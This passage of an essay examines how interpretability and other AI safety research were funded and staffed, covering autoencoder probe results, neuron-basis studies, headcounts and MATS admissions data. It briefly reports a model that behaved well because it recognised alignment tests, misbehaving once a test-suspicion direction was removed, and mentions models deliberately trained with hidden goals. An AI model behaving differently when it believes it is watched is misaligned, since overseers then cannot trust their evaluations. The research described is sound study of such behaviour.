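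In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on the practical problem of detecting harmful user requests. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of other kinds, including jailbreaks not in the training set. Their baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's activity.

| What the detector used | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
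|---|---|---|
| All the activity, with a linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Failed to fit even the training examples | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 features | Good | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| The autoencoder's reconstruction, with a linear probe | No figure | Significantly worse than the linear probe |

The last row helps explain the others. If the same kind of probe does worse on the reconstruction than on the original activity, the autoencoder has probably discarded information the probe needed. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

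Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The features did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team fixed this before the main test, which may have made the linear probe look better than it otherwise would have.

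One task on one model is weak evidence against a whole method. Smith and colleagues said their result would not have changed their plans on its own, but other groups had found similar failures when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. Later evidence has mostly supported this judgment. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data, where the true features are known, unlike in real models. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

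### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025, the team announced a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a network. Instead, they planned to choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and use the simplest method that worked.

They followed work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising them. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with suspecting a test, and when they subtracted that direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, despite years of effort to find cleaner directions.

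Nanda, Engels and colleagues also explained how they had misled themselves. They had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features, without knowing how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. This fits Wentworth's idea of streetlighting, since the scores kept improving and researchers could always publish the improvement. But the team also noticed a bias in themselves and their colleagues towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. This differs from Wentworth's story of people who turn away from difficulty, because these researchers had chosen a sophisticated method when an easier one would have worked.

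Critics thought the new programme selected even more strongly for easy problems. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of a theory before inventing it, and complained that most of the safety field no longer tried to solve alignment, though Ngo thought pragmatic interpretability was more principled than much of the rest. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers must always beat simple methods on a task, the work that survives will be whatever does so, whether or not it produces understanding.

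The team's rules partly support these critics. The team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and to drop it if there are no signs of progress. In the earlier example of grant renewals, frequent review removed nearly everyone who worked on hard problems. Nanda, Engels and colleagues reply that a researcher can try one approach after another to the same hard problem, and that curiosity-driven research attracts more people than its value justifies because researchers enjoy it. They agree that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven research, but disagree among themselves about how much of the field should.

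### The return to neurons

A year later, in October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the theory behind the autoencoders. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, had helped Olah with the original work on image models and argued that they had misread their evidence. Their main example of superposition was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. It was the only such circuit they published and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and nothing later in the network appears to recover the car feature. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape common to both.

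Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function. Each neuron has two poles because it can push its output up or down. Cammarata warns against taking the number too precisely, and earlier estimates were lower. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In an earlier experiment, which *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 35% of neurons in an ordinary model and 60% in a redesigned one. These studies used different models, tools and definitions of success, so the rise to 90% doesn't measure progress.

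Other studies tested the claim more precisely. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of another Qwen model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a second model could use to distinguish passages that made a neuron fire strongly from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

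*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" both times. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

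A network can be hard to understand even if its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures the share of neurons that 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep the rise in their prediction error to 2.9% or less. In the Gemma 3 family, that share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rises about twentyfold, so the largest model still needs far more of them. Media Monitor also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01% of the workings of leading models, and that Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Potts's criticism is less persuasive now that the November studies have tested parts of the hunch, but Hilton's remains serious. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the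 view that people can understand AI models.

The practical test that autoencoders failed also applies to neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that individual neurons can be used to steer a model about as well as trained methods, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One advantage of using neurons is that they need no extra training.

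### How quickly the field corrected itself

Researchers corrected their view of the tool much faster than their view of the theory. *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023. The first prominent negative results followed about 17 months later, and Google DeepMind changed its programme 26 months after the paper. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the superposition example in March 2020, and Cammarata publicly withdrew the original interpretation six and a half years later.

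The people who made both corrections had helped build the field and had little career incentive to correct it. Nanda had written the beginners' guides and co-wrote both sets of negative results. Dan Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change, since "most people pivot quietly", but thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems for this reason, and blamed the field's excessive deference to Olah. A healthier field might have run the simple comparisons in the first six months, when they would have saved the most work.

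Some researchers kept studying neurons throughout. In January 2026, nine months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons could explain a model's behaviour with as few units as autoencoder features. Tigges and colleagues cite other neuron studies from almost every year since 2021. The field could return to neurons more easily because this work had continued despite the bandwagon.

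Anthropic's team has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by decomposing them, but now gives more weight to research that could help safety work within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly new needs, such as investigating real incidents of misbehaviour, so the change was not simply an admission that the old tools had failed.

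Complete reverse-engineering is close to a hard problem in the sense used here, since there is no agreed measure of progress on it. Both companies moved people from it to more tractable work. If the total effort on it fell as a result, this would be displacement, and it would not appear in grant records because it happened inside companies. If Cammarata is right that networks are much easier to read than people thought, two of the largest teams also reduced their work on full understanding just as it became more promising.

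### Who paid for the growth

The compiler's dataset contains only $1.04 million in interpretability grants, although Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities linked to effective altruism have given "millions". Even a few million dollars could not have paid for the field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that pragmatic interpretability alone employs the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people. At $300,000 each per year, they would cost $9 million to $18 million annually, roughly 9 to 17 times the dataset's total for interpretability.

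Companies probably pay much of the difference. Employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked with people from nonprofits and universities to write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), an account of the area's unsolved questions. Investors have also put $50 million into Goodfire, about 48 times the recorded grants.

Philanthropists paid for much of the training. But the dataset counts general training programmes as field-building, so a donor could help train many interpretability researchers without making any grants labelled as interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS as a key way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning.

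A student with an open model and a free online notebook needs very little money to start. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who observed that people who had not yet begun a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Large grants were not available to these people, though the prospect of a well-paid job at an AI company may have influenced some of them. Doable research and the prospect of jobs together explain the growth better than grants do, but nobody has asked a representative sample of entrants why they chose the subject.

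### The case that people came because it was promising

A simpler explanation is that interpretability was a good idea. Other methods mostly judge a model by what it says and does, which becomes less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so people who read only the written reasoning will miss more.

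The research has also produced useful results. Besides the test on Sonnet 4.5, researchers have found hidden goals that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model, and evidence that models plan ahead when they write. Autoencoders helped with some of these discoveries. Nanda, Engels and colleagues still recommend them for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for, a different task from detecting something already known.

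Even the heavy investment in autoencoders was reasonable at first. A tool that could turn any model's activity into a readable list of concepts would have made almost every other problem in the area easier, so it was worth trying even if it was unlikely to work. But researchers made a mistake by refining it for more than a year before checking whether it beat a linear probe.

If researchers took up autoencoders because they looked promising, papers on them should become less common now that they look less so, allowing a year or so for projects already under way. If the papers keep appearing at the same rate and mainly report better reconstruction scores, Fujimura's snowball effect is the likelier explanation. The total of 657 papers for 2025 isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it combines autoencoders with probing and other topics, and work on many of those papers began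 before the negative results came out.

The strongest evidence of harm would be that another line of safety work shrank because researchers left it for interpretability. Nobody has shown this, and many interpretability researchers had not worked on safety before.

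## What hiring and training data show

Finding out whether a popular topic such as interpretability has drawn people away from another requires counting people rather than papers. The most detailed headcount dates from September 2025. Its compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations that work on AI safety, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. The totals were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in the same person's estimates for 2022. Nobody seems to have published an update for 2026, so the latest count predates the largest rise in funding.

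On these figures, technical research doubled in three years while its share of the field fell from 75% to 55%. That would be dilution, but the non-technical numbers are uncertain. The 2025 list gives 25 FTEs to a Cambridge centre where, according to a researcher there, perhaps a quarter of the work concerns the governance of very advanced AI. The baseline is also uncertain. In the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), one reader said that a Washington think tank had well under ten people focused on safety, whereas the 2025 list gives it 20.

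The compiler also cites Google Scholar, where 45 researchers used the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 did in 2025. Scholars choose their own tags, so some who added this one after 2022 may already have been doing the same work.

### Headcounts by topic

The compiler assigned each technical organisation to one topic. Adding up the organisations that were still active in 2025 gives these totals:

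| Topic | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 | 34% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 13% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Systems of several agents | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Eight smaller topics | 30 | 5% |

The rows come to 624, slightly more than the compiler's own total of 620.

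Several of these numbers are wrong or misleading. All 40 of Anthropic's people are counted under interpretability, although the company's safety researchers also work on control, oversight and many other areas. Without them, interpretability has 82 people. Apart Research, which helps newcomers start projects, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The miscellaneous row includes 48 people at MATS and at two centres that house other groups, so it partly measures training and office space. Britain's AI Security Institute has 50 people listed under evaluations, though it also runs the Alignment Project.

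The biggest gap in counts of AI safety researchers is in universities. An academic who works on technical safety objected that the counts omit many researchers who focus on safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation, and thought these omissions outweighed any double counting. The conference data support this, since most recent safety papers had no recorded tie to the field's organisations or funders.

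None of these errors changes the figure for agent foundations much. It consists of five people at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. A broader definition of theory would add the Alignment Research Center, a few people working on value learning, provable safety and brain-like AI, and two interpretability groups that mainly do mathematics. The total would then be 27 people, or about 4%.

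The list also shows an actual fall in agent foundations, from 18 people to 8, after MIRI, which had ten people on the topic, left technical research in 2024. This is the clearest case of displacement in any of the field's records, but MIRI moved to advocacy, much as Wentworth's invented Alice turned to governance, and its researchers were not drawn away by easier experiments.

The count misses two groups of theorists. It lists ARIA as a single person, although ARIA funds 15 mathematical projects elsewhere. It also leaves out almost all independent researchers, who make up a good part of the field. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 29% of the 72 respondents were doing alignment research independently. If theorists find it harder than other researchers to get jobs, a larger share of them will be working independently, so the count will miss more of them.

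Growth at organisations founded since 2023 has mostly been in evaluations and interpretability. These organisations have 243 of the 624 people. Of those 243, 165 work in one of these two areas and one works on agent foundations.

### Who enters the field

Newcomers typically learn about AI safety through a student group, a forum or an online course. Some then take a technical course such as ARENA or do a part-time project with a mentor. The next step is often a full-time fellowship, followed by a job at a company, a government institute or a nonprofit. Many people skip some of these steps. A manual check of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships found that only 12% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11% did another afterwards.

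MATS is the largest technical program among these fellowships, placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. It has published unusually detailed data on whom it admits, which we can use to partly check Wentworth's claims.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth complained that the field recruits ordinary science undergraduates through effective altruism clubs. At MATS, only about 20% of the fellows in roughly four recent programmes were undergraduates. The leading sources of applicants in one round were personal recommendations, posts on X, an online safety course, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Student groups brought in fewer applicants than any of these.

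Applicants have also become more qualified. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the following shares:

| Highest degree | Cohort 6 | Cohort 7 | Cohort 8 | Cohort 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 44% | 38% | 36% | 35% |
| Master's | 32% | 34% | 33% | 36% |
| Doctorate | 20% | 24% | 27% | 28% |

The written summary beside these figures describes a trend towards less formally qualified applicants, but the figures show the opposite. The mistake may come from the tenth cohort, where the doctoral share appears to drop to 8%. But that cohort's percentages add up to only 75%, so a quarter of its applicants are missing from the breakdown.

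The reviewer who said Wentworth had the facts about trainees wrong is therefore right, at least about MATS. Wentworth could still reply that clubs matter indirectly, because someone who joined one at 19 might apply at 25 on a friend's recommendation, and several of the other sources have close links to effective altruism. He also cares about ability more than degrees, and he doesn't think a doctorate in machine learning shows the physicist's level of skill he is looking for. MATS's tables can't be used to test this because they don't break applicants down by subject.

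The scoring system does show how a physicist might fare. For its empirical track in summer 2026, MATS had a language model grade applicants and combined the grades by this formula:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up 50% of the technical skills score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%, so mathematics counted for 7% of the total score. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience closely matched the projects they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant.

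Here are two invented applicants, graded out of 100:

| | Physicist | Machine learning student |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 95 | 75 |
| Match with the projects | Distant (× 0.60) | Direct (× 1) |
| Machine learning engineering | 40 | 85 |
| Software engineering | 50 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 100 | 60 |
| Soft skills | 70 | 70 |
| **Score** | **58** | **75** |
| Score without the multiplier | 77 | 75 |

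The multiplier reverses the order. This may be the right decision for a ten-week project that consists of running experiments on language models, because the physicist would spend much of the time learning the tools. But it also puts people from distant fields at a disadvantage when they apply, in addition to the work of learning a new subject. Physicists can avoid this disadvantage by applying for theory, where MATS lists theoretical physics among the backgrounds of strong candidates.

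### What selection rewards

MATS (2026) found that scores on a timed coding test helped predict who got into three of its cohorts. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among those admitted, the scores had essentially no relationship with how mentors later rated their work. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it much less weight.

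This suggests selection for what is easy to judge but doesn't prove it. MATS had already turned away many low scorers, so the fellows' scores varied less than the applicants' did, which by itself weakens any correlation. The mentors' ratings are also crude. They mostly reflect one overall impression of each fellow, and they measure performance in the programme, which may have little to do with whether the research makes AI safer.

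Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd, describes a tangible piece of research as practically a requirement for applicants. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, one applicant reports that mentors asked mostly about their work on a benchmark for dangerous knowledge and on tests of AI autonomy, and hardly at all about a survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine learning research close to a mentor's interests counts for much more than other experience, though this is one person's experience with a few mentors.

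Fellows then have about ten weeks. MATS expects a paper, report or formal result by the end, even for theoretical work, though it acknowledges that such work usually takes longer and expects many fellows to continue afterwards. Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* puts the recent success rate at roughly 80%. Because most applicants get the extension, people working on hard problems face much less pressure than they would under the harsh renewals in the earlier example. But fellows who have nothing to show after ten weeks may not apply.

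### How courses, forums and prizes shape beliefs

Applicants for the summer 2026 cohort also had to rank the risks from AI. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes how the programme scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS wanted to know whether applicants were working on safety for the right reasons, and it regards the score as an effective screen that is easy to run. References from people at AI safety organisations also predicted mentors' choices better than other references did.

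A fellowship has good reason to want people who share its purpose. But questions that select for them could also screen out people who think the field has its priorities wrong, including some who would open up neglected topics.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this sort of influence in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions by which a community decides what it knows. They traced the origins of the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, then examined how the community develops and spreads these ideas through careers advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping communities have merged into one. According to CITP, the Princeton technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research in progress,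 this community combines moral convictions with claims about knowledge, and its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

Their account suggests that funding could redirect research even when no grant names a topic. A donor pays for careers advice, the adviser tells a student which problems matter most, and the student picks one. Grant records would list the donation under field-building, the largest category in the itemised grants.

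But a description of a culture can't show how much effect any part of it had. A student who takes a safety course and then works on deception may have taken the course because they were already interested in deception. Ahmed and colleagues also chose to study this community in depth without comparing it with others, so they can't say whether its courses and prizes shape beliefs more than a doctorate in physics or economics does. And they studied the field's core, while the outsiders who write most of the new conference papers may never have read the forums or entered a competition.

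### What companies and other employers want

Companies help train the people they later hire. Anthropic's mentors at MATS share one application, and their areas include AI control, scalable oversight, model internals, model welfare, security and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Staff pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows try some for about a week, then state their preferences. Whoever pitched the project usually becomes the primary mentor and makes the main decisions. MATS says fellows in this group often go on to long-term jobs at organizations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI.

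All the research areas that Anthropic's mentors list under MATS's empirical track involve experiments on language models. Pure theory would be surprising in an empirical track, but the list is still good evidence about what a newcomer should work on to impress an Anthropic researcher. The company's interpretability team has also turned towards research with nearer uses, so a theory that would take ten years to become useful would do little to impress it.

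MATS divides researchers into Connectors, who define new research agendas, Iterators, who develop an agenda through experiments, and Amplifiers, who help teams grow. According to the Cognitive Revolution interview, employers have historically wanted Iterators most, but this is starting to change. Growing organisations need more managers, and AI agents can do more of the engineering. If experiments become easy enough to run, people with good ideas for them may become harder to find than people who can run them, which could help researchers who were never strong programmers.

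Fellows seem to know what employers look for. In a 2025 MATS survey, alumni most often said the programme had given them better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS reported that the biggest remaining obstacles to a safety career after an earlier programme were a lack of publications and funding. One respondent to the 2024 survey had about ten project ideas and planned to start with "the quicker, tractable ones", preferably those that would connect with other people's work.

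The records of where alumni end up are less reliable. Fewer than half of those eligible replied to the 2024 survey, and people who had left the field had less reason to reply. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and one worked on AI capabilities. A correction listed three such alumni, two of them on Anthropic's pretraining team, which trains its base models. The 2025 survey reports that 94% of the latest cohort's respondents worked for an AI safety organisation and 100% for a leading AI company. These categories must overlap or contain errors, so the figures can't show how many alumni joined companies. A rough estimate for all nine fellowships is that 4.5% of alumni work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

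### Whether people follow jobs or jobs follow needs

Staff are concentrated in evaluations and interpretability, perhaps because newcomers choose topics that lead to jobs. Alternatively, employers may need testers and interpretability researchers for their own reasons, and hire people who already wanted to do the work.

A list of staff looks the same whether newcomers who want to do theory fail to find jobs or switch to experimental work before applying. In a hypothetical group of 100 newcomers, 30 want to do theory, and employers have 4 theory posts and 46 experimental ones. If nobody changes topic, 4 theorists find jobs and 26 don't. If 20 of the theorists retrain as experimenters before they apply, employers still hire 4 theorists and 46 experimenters. A funder who created 20 new theory posts could fill them at once in the first case, but in the second would have to persuade some of those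 who retrained to return to theory.

Evaluations are the best evidence that needs came first. The three evaluations organisations in the headcount all date from 2023, when language models had just become widely used and the British government decided it wanted its own testers. Students looking for jobs didn't cause that decision. Control research has a similar explanation. Kidd thinks most of the field's people and money now support a plan to build AI that can safely help with alignment research. That plan requires ways to supervise an AI that might not be trustworthy.

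There are also signs that more people want to do theory than can find a place. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the summer 2026 cohort, whose applicants could choose several tracks:

| Track chosen | Applied | Reached the final stage | Ranked by a mentor group | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
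| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 |

Nearly a third of applicants chose theory, far above its share of jobs. In the final stage, mentors ranked 33% of theory applicants as people they might take, compared with 23% of empirical applicants. But only 48% of the ranked theory applicants got an offer, compared with 73% of the ranked empirical applicants, and the rest went on a waiting list. This is what you would expect if theory lacked places rather than good candidates.

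That reading is uncertain because applicants could choose more than one track. Only 19 of the 126 people with offers had not chosen the empirical track, so at least 17 of the 36 in the theory row had chosen both, and some of them may have joined an empirical project. Ticking an extra box also takes almost no effort. The theory track includes AI welfare and the mathematics of interpretability as well as agent foundations. MATS could largely resolve this by publishing which mentors made each offer and what its theory fellows were working on two years later.
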